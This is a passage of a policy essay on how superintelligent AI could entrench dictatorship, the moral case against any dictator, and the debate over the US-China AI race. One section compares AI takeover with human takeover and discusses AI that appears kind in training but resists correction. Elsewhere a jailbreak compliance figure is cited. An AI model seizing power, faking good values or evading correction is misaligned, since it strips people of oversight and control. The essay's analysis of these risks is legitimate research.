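Caplan thinks the existence of freer countries was probably the main reason new leaders moderated totalitarian rule. Senior officials could see that people in those countries were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime that rules one country can cut off contact with others, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then misses out on foreign ideas and falls behind. Eventually its neighbours may be strong enough to remove it at little risk to themselves.

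AI could weaken this dilemma. A closed country with automated researchers might produce enough ideas itself, and contact with other countries would not demoralise those researchers. The country would still need enough chips and energy to keep pace with the rest of the world. MacAskill adds that a weaker state could survive indefinitely if technology made defence much easier than attack. In the past, periods when defence had the advantage have ended when somebody invented a better way to attack, but that might stop happening once there was little left to invent.

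A regime that ruled the whole world would face none of this pressure. Nobody could invade it, its officials would have no freer country to envy, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind. Caplan adds that a few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be nearly as stable, because each would only have to keep up with other stagnant societies. They would be at risk if one of them liberalised and made the others look bad.

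Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years, and then last for at least another thousand, at 5%. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries never fell and 25% if it fell to one. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. These numbers are guesses, as Caplan admits, but the 250-fold difference between his two conditional estimates shows how much weight he gives to the survival of independent countries.

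Caplan expected any world government to develop gradually and to begin as a democracy. Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, had suggested to him that a country might instead use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the others. Caplan thought it highly implausible that the first country to make such a breakthrough could keep it to itself long enough to do that. If he was wrong, his 5% estimate is probably too low.

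## The moral case against any dictator, and the exceptions people propose

The fourth premise is that rule by a dictator with superintelligent AI would be very bad. Few people would need persuading if the dictator were Stalin. But the claim covers every dictator, including clever and well-meaning ones, so it needs more than a list of monsters. The moral argument for it has four premises of its own:

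1. Nobody can know a ruler's aims well enough in advance.
2. The contest for absolute power favours ruthless people, and holding power may change them for the worse.
3. Nobody could correct such a ruler's mistakes.
4. Less concentrated arrangements are available.

### Judging a ruler in advance

Experienced politicians have badly misjudged dictators they met in person. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler. Winston Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler but that he himself was not wrong about Stalin, and Harry Truman also expected Stalin to keep his agreements. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) collects these examples but notes that politicians may say such things to hold an alliance together. Many famous intellectuals also praised dictators, though they had no alliance to protect.

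Psychological tests would not help much at present. Most tests for traits such as callousness are interviews or questionnaires, and a clever candidate can lie in both. And much of the research on psychopaths involves prison inmates, who may differ from psychopaths clever enough to avoid getting caught.

Suppose one candidate in ten would become a tyrant, and a test passes all the decent candidates but also half of the tyrants. One in 19 of those who pass would then be a tyrant. Voters could accept that risk in a prime minister, whom they can dismiss, but it is much more serious if no one can ever remove the ruler. If the job attracted so many tyrants that they made up half the candidates, one in three of those who passed would be a tyrant.

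Even an honest candidate for dictator might be wrong about what they would do with the power superintelligence could provide, because nobody has ever held that kind of power.

### Ruthless people and absolute power

Althaus and Baumann describe four "dark" traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating people without regard for morality), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They see strong signs of such traits in Hitler, Mao, Stalin and many other dictators. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler ordered the filming of the executions of men who had plotted to kill him, and his minister Albert Speer recalled that he loved the film. People reluctant to betray or murder are at a disadvantage where rivals settle disputes that way.

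But historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge. Political instability and extremist ideology may also explain more of the harm than personality does. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020) compares living politicians. More than 1,800 scholars rated 157 leaders who ran in elections between 2016 and 2019, and the 14 leaders with autocratic tendencies scored higher on dark traits. However, the scholars may have scored strongmen harshly because they disliked them, and winning an election takes different qualities from winning a power struggle inside a dictatorship.

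AI could put less brutal people in a position to take absolute power. The head of a company whose AI suddenly pulled ahead would not need to have killed anyone. But that person would still have to want unchecked power and be willing to break the law to get it, which would deter many of the people best suited to hold it.

The evidence that power itself corrupts people is weaker. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers covering 14,871 people and found that making people feel powerful for a short time had no significant overall effect on how helpful they were. Brief experiments, however, reveal little about what decades of absolute rule do to a person. Arizona State University's *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) describes a review of more than 400 studies, which found that power amplifies emotions and the traits leaders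 already have. That could make a kind ruler kinder, but it would also make a ruthless one more dangerous, so the contest for power could produce bad rulers even if power corrupted nobody.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

The economist Amartya Sen uses famine to show what happens when nobody can make a government change course. *Democracy as a Universal Value* (Sen, 1999) argues that no independent democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a substantial famine. Famines mostly kill the poor, and a government can prevent deaths by, for example, paying poor people to do public works so they can buy food. A government that faces elections and hostile newspapers has strong reasons to act. India's last famine before independence came in 1943, under British rule, and Sen writes that famines then disappeared. In China, nearly 30 million people died between 1958 and 1961 while the government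 kept its disastrous policies in place for three years.

China's leaders received some warnings about the Great Leap Forward. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised it in a letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him, and the famine continued. A superintelligent adviser might have predicted the famine much sooner, but it could not have made Mao listen.

Elections alone don't guarantee a quick response to hunger either. Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 had elected governments and still suffered deadly food crises, though on a far smaller scale than China's.

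Figures for mass killing also support the case against dictators. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, 30% to other authoritarian regimes and less than 3% to democracies. This comparison makes democracies look better than they should, because few people lived in one for much of that time. It also leaves out unintended famines, including those in Britain's colonies.

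Comparisons that allow for such differences find a less consistent pattern. *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (2007) covers 1820 to 1998 and finds massacres less likely at very high levels of democracy, but no steady decline as countries become more democratic. *Rulers as Mass Murderers* suggests a reason, finding that mass killings were less common where other institutions could block a leader's decisions, while the level of political participation made no clear difference. Some of that study's cases come from *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff 2003), which examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. If this result is right, the most important protection is an institution that can block the leader's decisions, which a dictatorship by definition lacks.

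Democracies can nevertheless abuse people for decades. The political scientists David Cingranelli and Skip Mark record an atrocity in any year when a government's agents commit widespread unlawful killings of civilians along with another widespread abuse, such as torture. In The African Mirror's *Atrocities take place in democratic nations as well as autocratic ones*, they report that India, the world's largest democracy, met this standard in 38 years between 1981 and 2022, as many as Iran. They grade severity by the kinds of abuse, not the number of deaths, so dictatorships may still have killed far more people. But their finding shows that citizens who have the power to correct their government may not use it.

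### What counts as a less concentrated arrangement

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. But with wider access, more people could use the technology to make weapons.

The argument against dictators doesn't require giving everyone a superintelligence. Very few people can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and the president, who has that authority, can be elected only twice. A small group could likewise operate a superintelligence under strict security if courts, legislators or voters could still remove its members. This arrangement would fail if the group could use the AI to prevent its own removal.

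### A benevolent dictator with good advice

Althaus and Baumann name several people who rose to power in fairly autocratic systems and governed relatively well, including Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, King Juan Carlos I of Spain and the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. Lee argued that firm rule helps a poor country grow. Sen replies that Singapore is a selective example, since democratic Botswana also grew extremely fast. He adds that studies of many countries find no clear link between democracy and growth in either direction.

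The other two examples are less encouraging than they look. Juan Carlos inherited Franco's powers in 1975 and is admired largely because he helped Spain become a democracy. Marcus Aurelius left the empire to his son Commodus, who ruled so badly that members of his household had him killed. AI might prevent bad heirs from taking over by keeping a good ruler alive, but people would then live with that ruler's mistakes indefinitely.

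The exception is most persuasive when a ruler means well, has a superhuman adviser and follows its advice. Such a ruler might prevent famines and wars more reliably than any parliament. But even a perfect forecast can't determine how much freedom people should give up for safety, or how much animal suffering matters. The ruler would have to decide these questions for everyone, and nobody could make him keep listening to the adviser.

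Sen argues that people work out what they value partly by talking to one another. In the Indian state of Kerala, public discussion of how large families affected young women and the wider community helped reduce the fertility rate to 1.7 children per woman without coercion, while China's rate was 1.9 after decades of compulsory limits. Such discussion might change citizens' minds in ways no one predicted, so a dictator who asked AI to predict what they would decide could get it wrong. Sen also considers taking part in politics valuable in itself, so even well-fed and contented subjects would lose something. Someone who values only happiness could reject that last point.

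A benevolent ruler could also let a court or legislature overrule him, in which case he would no longer be a dictator. He might refuse, saying that voters would choose somebody worse, and he might be right. But a tyrant would say the same thing, and their subjects would have no safe way to find out which kind of ruler they had.

### A dictator as the lesser evil

Some people would accept a dictator to prevent a greater disaster, such as a takeover by misaligned AI or a nuclear war. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies, normally for no more than six months. The system worked for centuries, until generals whose armies were loyal to them personally took the office without a time limit. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and only assassination ended his rule. Emergency powers are much safer when somebody can enforce their end date, and an army of obedient machines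 could make that impossible.

During the Cold War, people asked whether worldwide communist rule would be worse than nuclear war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in 1958 that it would be better than human extinction, partly because a tyranny can soften with time. The philosopher Sidney Hook was willing to risk war to resist communist rule. If AI could keep a tyranny from ever softening, Russell's case would be weaker. Most nuclear wars would also probably leave survivors who could rebuild, so accepting a permanent dictator would be harder to justify as a way to avoid nuclear war than as a way to avoid extinction.

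Anyone who proposes this exception has to show that no accountable government could prevent the disaster and that the dictator would. The second claim is doubtful. Althaus and Baumann expect ruthless people to take more risks and ignore more warning signs when developing advanced AI, which would make an AI takeover more likely. Nuclear-armed rivals might also have reason to attack a country whose leader was about to dominate the world. The people who insist that only a dictator can save everyone may well want to be that dictator.

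### A democracy that rules people who cannot vote

Millions of people in Bengal died of famine in 1943 under British rule. Britain was by then a democracy in which almost every adult could vote, but the voters who could dismiss its government were not the people going hungry. ThePrint, in a discussion of Sen's work, notes that colonial India had no democracy and that its press faced severe restrictions on reporting and criticism.

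A country with superintelligence could have a dictator's power over the rest of the world, which was one of the complaints about the coups report. Even an elected American government that dominated the world would in practice be a dictator to foreigners.

In an online discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian sociologist points out that the United States encouraged the 1965 and 1966 massacres in Indonesia, which killed between 500,000 and one million people. One of the essay's writers agrees that the United States bears substantial responsibility, but adds that American officials had to hide their Cold War operations from Congress and the public. The U.S. government later declassified documents about the killings, so Americans could debate and condemn what it had done.

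This openness makes a democracy less dangerous to foreigners than an equally powerful dictatorship, because some voters and journalists will object on their behalf. It didn't save anyone in Indonesia, though. Anyone who opposes dictators because nobody can correct them should also want the rest of the world to be able to restrain a democracy with superintelligence.

### Would a takeover by AI be better?

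A takeover by AI systems acting on their own might conceivably be less bad than one by a human dictator. Tom Davidson leans towards that view in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he calls a rough research note.

Davidson argues first that AI is likely to be nicer than people on average. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, while developers put great effort into rewarding models for being kind and honest, and can monitor them far more closely than society monitors anyone. But the average person or AI system would not take over the world, so the comparison that matters is between the people and the AI systems that would.

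AI systems that seize power could be worse than people who do, even if AI has better values on average, because the values of future AI are much more uncertain. Suppose people's moral character follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI's follows one with a better average of 1 but a standard deviation of 2. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the people who did so would score about −2.4 on average and the AI systems about −2.9.

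Davidson thinks this picture is too simple, because seizing power depends more on whether someone respects the law and accepts correction than on how good their goals are. Developers might fail to make an AI accept correction but still give it fairly decent goals. But a person who took over the world would probably have strong dark traits, and might act out of revenge or sadism. Davidson also expects a superintelligence to avoid the disastrous mistakes that a human ruler might make, although a ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

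He also gives reasons for doubt. Future developers may train AI mostly on automated tasks that reward getting work done, with much less emphasis on kindness. If such a system took over, it might use the future for something of almost no value to people. Training also rewards AI for appearing kind, and a takeover would suggest that the appearance had been misleading. A human ruler with complete security and unlimited wealth, meanwhile, would have less reason to mistreat anyone. In a discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the website LessWrong, one commenter recalls that several people had considered the question earlier and decided that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

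Nobody has seen either kind of takeover, so confidence in either answer would be misplaced. The comparison still matters for policies that reduce one danger while increasing the other. For instance, putting all AI development under one leader might allow more time for safety work, but it is much harder to justify if the leader could turn out to be as dangerous as the AI.

### A future led by the CCP or by the U.S. government

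People also disagree about whether a future dominated by the CCP would be worse than one dominated by the U.S. government. Neither would necessarily be a dictatorship, because others in the country might still be able to remove the leader.

The best argument that a CCP-led future would be worse starts with the party's treatment of dissidents and minorities, including the mass detentions in Xinjiang. A party that no longer feared revolt might tolerate more free speech, but entrenched authoritarian governments have seldom relaxed much. Censorship could also do lasting harm by preventing moral progress. Campaigns against slavery and for women's right to vote began with arguments that many powerful people disliked, and a government that controls public debate could suppress the next such argument before it spread. This is an objection to the party's system rather than to Chinese culture, since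 Taiwan shares much of that culture and is a democracy.

On the other side, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* criticises the Chinese Communist Party but also describes how it replaced Mao's fanaticism with a pragmatic approach that lifted a billion people out of poverty. A government can also be repressive at home without being aggressive abroad. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, whereas the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and helped overthrow an elected government in Iran in 1953. But China was much weaker than the United States for most of that time, so its restraint may not last if it becomes dominant. American democracy could also fail. The essay points to growing polarisation and falling trust in institutions, and a president with powerful AI might escape removal.

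The essay's survey of 1,084 people gives little support to the hope that a secular government would at least be free of the religious wish to punish unbelievers forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11% to 14% of respondents agreed that humanity should create hell if it didn't exist and also thought that at least 1% of people deserved unbearable pain forever. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19% to 25% held both views. However, online surveys are an unreliable guide to such strange questions, and the Chinese public doesn't choose its government's policies.

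How much it seems to matter whether the American or Chinese government controls superintelligence depends partly on values. The difference might be modest for someone who cares only about average welfare, because either government could use superintelligence to make people healthy and rich. It is much larger for someone who values self-government for its own sake. Pluralism, meaning room for many competing ways of life and ideas, could matter even to someone who cares only about welfare, if the best possible future depends on ideas nobody has had yet. People outside both countries may care most about how each government treats foreigners, and the American record on that is much less reassuring.

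On balance, the U.S. government is safer than China's as long as courts, legislators and voters can still restrain it. A president who escaped those checks would remove the main reason for preferring it.

### What the word "any" depends on

Most would-be dictators are dangerous because their aims are hidden and the contests for power are ruthless, but better tests or unusual luck might produce an exception. The premise that nobody could correct a dictator's mistakes applies to every dictator, because a dictator is by definition someone whom nobody can overrule. The case against any dictator therefore depends on this premise. It also depends on a less concentrated arrangement of power being available, since even an uncorrectable ruler might be better than extinction.

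Someone might reject the premise about mistakes because they expect a ruler with superintelligent advice to make no serious ones. They could then accept some dictators in principle, but they would need strong evidence that both the ruler and the AI were trustworthy before either took power. No current leader or AI system comes close to that standard, so they should oppose every candidate for now.

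Others, certain that their values are right, might see no need to correct a ruler who shares them, but they can't choose who takes power. If ten groups with incompatible values have equal chances of installing a dictator, each has a 90% chance of living under another group's dictator. Most of them would do better to agree on a government that none of them fully controls.

Someone who thinks there is no alternative can reject the claim more consistently. They would still have reason to keep the emergency ruler's powers as narrow and brief as possible, and to make sure beforehand that someone else could revoke them.

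## The argument that democracies must stay ahead of China

Many people who fear a dictator with superintelligence conclude that the United States and its allies must build it before China does. They reason that the leading country could gain a decisive advantage, or at least set the rules for everyone else, and that China's government would use that position for repression at home and coercion abroad. They also think democracies would use the position better and can stay ahead at acceptable risk.

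### From Aschenbrenner's essay to Anthropic's scenarios

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who soon afterwards founded an AI-focused investment fund, argued in "The Free World Must Prevail" in June 2024 that democracies must stay ahead of China. He expected superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. A dictator who had it could conquer other countries and police his own country with robots that never disobey. Aschenbrenner thought a treaty was unlikely to hold, because whoever broke it could gain a permanent lead. He hoped instead that an alliance of democracies would build a lead of about two years. When China's leaders saw that they could not win, the United States would offer them non-interference and a share of the benefits if they accepted limits on dangerous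 AI.

Anthropic then made a similar argument. Amodei wrote an essay on export controls in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model. He told ChinaTalk that newcomers to the subject had misread DeepSeek's low costs, which continued an existing trend. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the CCP close the gap.

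Anthropic published the fullest version of this argument, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, in May 2026. It is less dramatic than Aschenbrenner's essay and describes a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. The contest is over who has the best models, who adopts them fastest, who sells them to the world and who stays politically stable. Anthropic considers model quality the most important of the four.

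In its preferred scenario, the American government has tightened chip controls and curbed distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. If an American company makes a breakthrough that year, China does not match it until 2029 or 2030. Democracies set the rules for AI, and Chinese AI companies sell little outside a narrow group of autocracies.

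In the other scenario, the government leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China's army and industry adopt them faster than America's do. Cheap Chinese models, running in data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba, spread through poorer countries, and Chinese military hackers gain access to infrastructure in most of the world.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding calls this a false choice in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. For example, American models might be two years ahead while Chinese factories make better use of weaker ones, or Chinese models might be nearly as good but have hardly any users.

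Anthropic would profit from other measures besides the chip controls it recommends. Action against distillation would protect its models, and official promotion of American AI would bring it customers. *Are the US' AI models better than China's?* (Wu, 2026) describes how Chinese companies are already reducing margins on premium AI with models that are cheap and good enough for mass use. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. But the company also turned away some customers in September 2025, when it barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms from China and other restricted regions.

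### What a lead of some months buys

Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimates the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of a century of progress in a decade allows a rough check on how long a lead would have to be. At that pace, ten times the normal one, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress, about the same as the lead in the Gulf War, but a six-month lead would equal only five years. For a six-month lead to equal 25 years, the middle of his range, military technology would have to advance 50 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner thinks such acceleration is possible, because a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it. Anthropic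 puts the current American lead at "at least several months", so today's lead would be decisive only if progress became extraordinarily fast.

Even then, it would take time to turn a design into a weapon that armed forces can use. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that brilliant ideas for drone swarms would still have to pass through factories, supply contracts and military training, and that people would disagree about thousands of small decisions along the way. Suppose American companies develop a new capability six months before Chinese companies do, and the American armed forces need three years to put it into service. If China's forces also need three years, the Americans will have it to themselves for six months. If China's forces need only two, they will have it six months before the Americans.

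Anthropic expects much shorter delays. It writes that a government could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years", citing the speed of weapons development in the war in Ukraine. Ding replies that people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there.

The claim is more convincing for hacking, which needs no factory. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Ding doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders, and finds it unclear whether Chinese law would require a company to hand over the vulnerabilities its model found. Still, a few months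 is enough time to repair or break into a great deal of software.

### Nuclear weapons

China, unlike Iraq in 1991, has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could overcome even these, with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

Fearon thinks this very unlikely. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it has not been able to make the Kim family give up theirs. An AI-equipped attacker would have to destroy every weapon at once or stop every one launched. If it had a 99% chance of destroying each weapon, independently of the others, it would have a 61% chance of destroying an entire arsenal of 50, but only a 5% chance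 of destroying one of 300.

Fearon argues that more intelligence wouldn't remove the main obstacles to such an attack. Nobody can rehearse it at full scale. The defender can add decoys, and if a general chooses a plan by tossing a coin in private, the attacker can't predict the choice. A country that faced near-perfect missile defences could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities or deliver them underwater. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence.

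Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. In their view, people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon makes an exception for AI capable of highly effective mind control. But the obstacles he describes come from missing information and unreliable hardware, which even a superintelligence would face, so the burden of proof is on those who expect a disarming attack to work.

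A Chinese lead in AI could do harm even if nuclear deterrence holds. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, by Goldstein and Salib (2025), concludes that in that case, a United States that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the globe. For instance, it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Fearon adds that AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. However, he expects AI to favour defenders overall, because attackers must cross open ground, exposed to better sensors and weapons.

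Deterrence would also protect the CCP. If Fearon is right, an American lead could not remove a nuclear-armed dictator in Beijing, just as American power has not removed the one in Pyongyang. Staying ahead might limit what such a dictator did to other countries, but it would do little for the people he ruled.

### Factories, electricity and adoption

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he considers Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks, "Lead in what?" An American model might solve the hardest mathematics problems while Chinese AI runs in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. AI-driven drones also require minerals, components, energy, engineers and trained military units. Bauschard finds leaderboard rankings largely uninformative, but he would worry about a specific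 gap, such as Chinese cyberattacks that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from.

China is strong in several of these areas. Aschenbrenner wrote that in a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. In 2024 China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots. If AI makes it possible to build robot factories that build more robot factories, the country that starts with more factories could grow faster even with slightly weaker models. Anthropic partly agrees, warning that faster adoption in China could outweigh an American lead in models.

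Ding doubts that China would adopt AI faster. Alibaba is a giant in cloud computing, but Chinese businesses as a whole use the cloud at half the American rate. He also finds that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to spread. Electricity changed armies gradually, and mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. If AI follows that pattern, a lead in 2028 will matter much less than how well each country adopts AI over the following decades.

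AI might spread faster than electricity did because it can help install itself. One reader of Ding's newsletter objected that Ding barely considers the possibility of very rapid improvement in AI. Four months later, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. But faster research doesn't by itself reorganise an army or a hospital, so Ding and Amodei could both be right.

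A short lead would not produce a vast economic advantage either, unless growth became explosive. Aschenbrenner imagines economies growing by tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, a country that started two years early would have grown by 69% before its rival began, which would pay for a much bigger army. A country that started six months early would have grown by 14%, which would hardly change the balance of power.

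### What the Chinese government would do with it

The mass detentions in Xinjiang leave little doubt that the CCP would use better AI for repression. But it doesn't need to lead the world in AI to do so. *Why China Will Rule AI* (Gardels, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that people in China were using more than 140 trillion tokens of AI a day by June 2026. That is five times the 28 trillion a day needed to read messages en masse, as described earlier. The minister's figure covers all uses of AI, and he had no reason to understate it. Still, it suggests that a model a year or two behind the frontier would be good enough for mass surveillance, and that China has the capacity to run one.

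Anthropic also fears that Chinese leadership in AI would strengthen repression in other countries. Ding calls that "a big leap" and cites two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller. They point out that the internet failed to liberalise China, Russia or Iran, and they doubt that Chinese-style networks would make other governments more repressive unless those governments already wanted to be. The trade in surveillance AI partly supports their view, because autocracies and weak democracies bought more of it from China when they faced unrest. Better tools would still help governments that want them, but those governments don't need the world's best model, so an American lead might not stop the sales.

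The argument is stronger when applied to coercion of other countries. Amodei writes that projects associated with the CCP could enable it to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Bauschard sees a contradiction because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that Chinese AI will obey Beijing. This is not quite fair, since in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run that risk too and describes domination as the danger if they avoid it. Bauschard has a better point when he asks how a modest lead would turn into domination. China would probably need a large lead to overpower the United States, but a much smaller one might be enough to coerce a neighbour without nuclear weapons.

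### Can open societies control AI at all?

The case for democracies rests mainly on their ability to correct mistakes. Aschenbrenner writes that he trusts free debate and experiment because he doesn't know what the right values are.

Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, thinks open societies are at a disadvantage. Scientists and popes issue warnings about AI, legislators respond slowly, the public suspects that companies asking for regulation want a cartel, and the American president dismisses the worries as a hoax. No institution has the authority to impose control, so Gardels thinks the best hope is that the companies slow down voluntarily. China's ruling party has that authority, and he expects it to stop any machine that threatens its dominance.

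His argument gives a reason to doubt that a democracy would manage superintelligence safely, but it doesn't make dictators less worrying. He describes power in China as "nearly impossible ever to lose", and a party that made superintelligence obey it would be even harder to remove. The authority to give orders also doesn't solve the technical problem of getting AI to follow them. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of last year. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but the figures suggest that the party's tight control over what models say about politics has not extended to other dangers.

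Democracies have shown some ability to restrain their own governments, as when a federal court blocked the Trump administration's retaliation against Anthropic. Gardels is right that controlling a technology is a different task, and the United States has not yet proved that it can control AI.

### Keeping a lead without cutting corners

American companies have so far kept only a short lead over Chinese ones, partly because advances leak. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 that poor security at American laboratories made it trivial for China to infiltrate them, and that the key ideas behind a model could be explained in a one-hour call. If China got a stolen copy of an AI system that could do AI research, it could start automating its own research at once. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

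Chinese companies can also learn from American models without breaking into anything. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the abilities Chinese companies develop with their own chips, talent and data from those they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The distinction matters because a company that can copy each new model within six months will stay six months behind no matter how fast the leader goes. Making copying harder would lengthen the lead.

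Copying explains only part of the Chinese companies' progress, though. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also credit the companies' efficiency. Stopping all copying might therefore slow them down without securing a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Anthropic claims that a lead of that size would also make AI safer. When Chinese companies are close behind, American ones feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Aschenbrenner thinks a large lead would give a country time to work on safety. A country two years ahead could pause for six months to make sure it controlled its AI and still be 18 months ahead, whereas a country two months ahead would fall behind during the same pause.

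But a two-year lead over China would not stop Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from racing one another, and Amodei himself blames commercial incentives for a possible "race to the bottom". A lead also makes AI safer only if someone is willing to slow down and give some of it up. In Anthropic's preferred scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, which suggests that nobody has given up much of it.

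Ding is not convinced that a large lead is safer in general. He cites a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which competing teams know only their own progress. Adding teams makes the outcome more dangerous when capability is low but less dangerous when it is higher. This result is about the number of competitors, not the size of a lead, so it casts only indirect doubt on Anthropic's claim.

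Anthropic also expects talks with China on AI safety to go best while the United States has a large advantage, because it would have more influence. The early nuclear age is a discouraging precedent. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries signed their first agreement to limit strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A country that is far behind may see safety rules as a way to keep it there. Bauschard warns that it may also act before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. Ding adds that tighter chip controls would make cooperation harder.

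### A lead for democracies or for Washington?

Aschenbrenner hopes for an alliance of democracies but writes that "the United States must win". Anthropic's paper calls for democracies to lead, but every frontier company in its preferred scenario is American. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands help make the AI chips, but their voters have no say over what the models do or whom they obey.

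The argument supports keeping enough advanced AI in accountable hands to resist coercion by China, but it doesn't show that one government should be far ahead of everyone, including its own allies. Such a lead could become dangerous if that country's leader could no longer be removed from power, because no other country would be strong enough to resist.

To take some invented numbers, suppose the CCP has a 10% chance of dominating the world if the United States has no large lead, and a 2% chance if it does. Suppose also that the lead would allow an American president who had escaped all domestic checks to dominate the world instead. If the chance of a president escaping those checks is 5%, the lead reduces the total risk from 10% to 7%. If the chance is above 8%, the lead increases the total risk. Anyone who wants the United States to be far ahead therefore has to judge how likely its president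 is to escape those checks.

Fearon writes that if AI could really provide unlimited power, no mechanism of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it, so racing to get it first would make little sense. Allies could reduce the danger by insisting on a share of control in return for the chips and machines they supply. But they have that leverage only while the United States needs those supplies, and an American government with superintelligence might soon learn to make them itself.

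## How the race itself could raise the danger

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race for superintelligence could start a war, end in loss of control or leave the winner's own citizens under a dictator. Their argument accepts, for the sake of argument, an assumption often made by people who want the United States to race, that the first country to build superintelligence could overpower every rival. They conclude that if superintelligence is that powerful, countries should not race to build it.

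The paper's title refers to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to develop AGI.

The argument depends on two assumptions borrowed from people who favour racing. The first is that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive advantage, and the second is that governments understand this and care about survival above all else. The first assumption is demanding, because AI would have to improve too suddenly for rivals to catch up and would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other countries would stay roughly level and nobody would gain much from racing.

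The argument is therefore a better reply to Aschenbrenner, who expects a sudden leap, than to Anthropic, which expects a long contest. Katzke and Futerman object to a sprint for superintelligence, but not to the United States keeping a general lead in technology.

### Why a rival might attack

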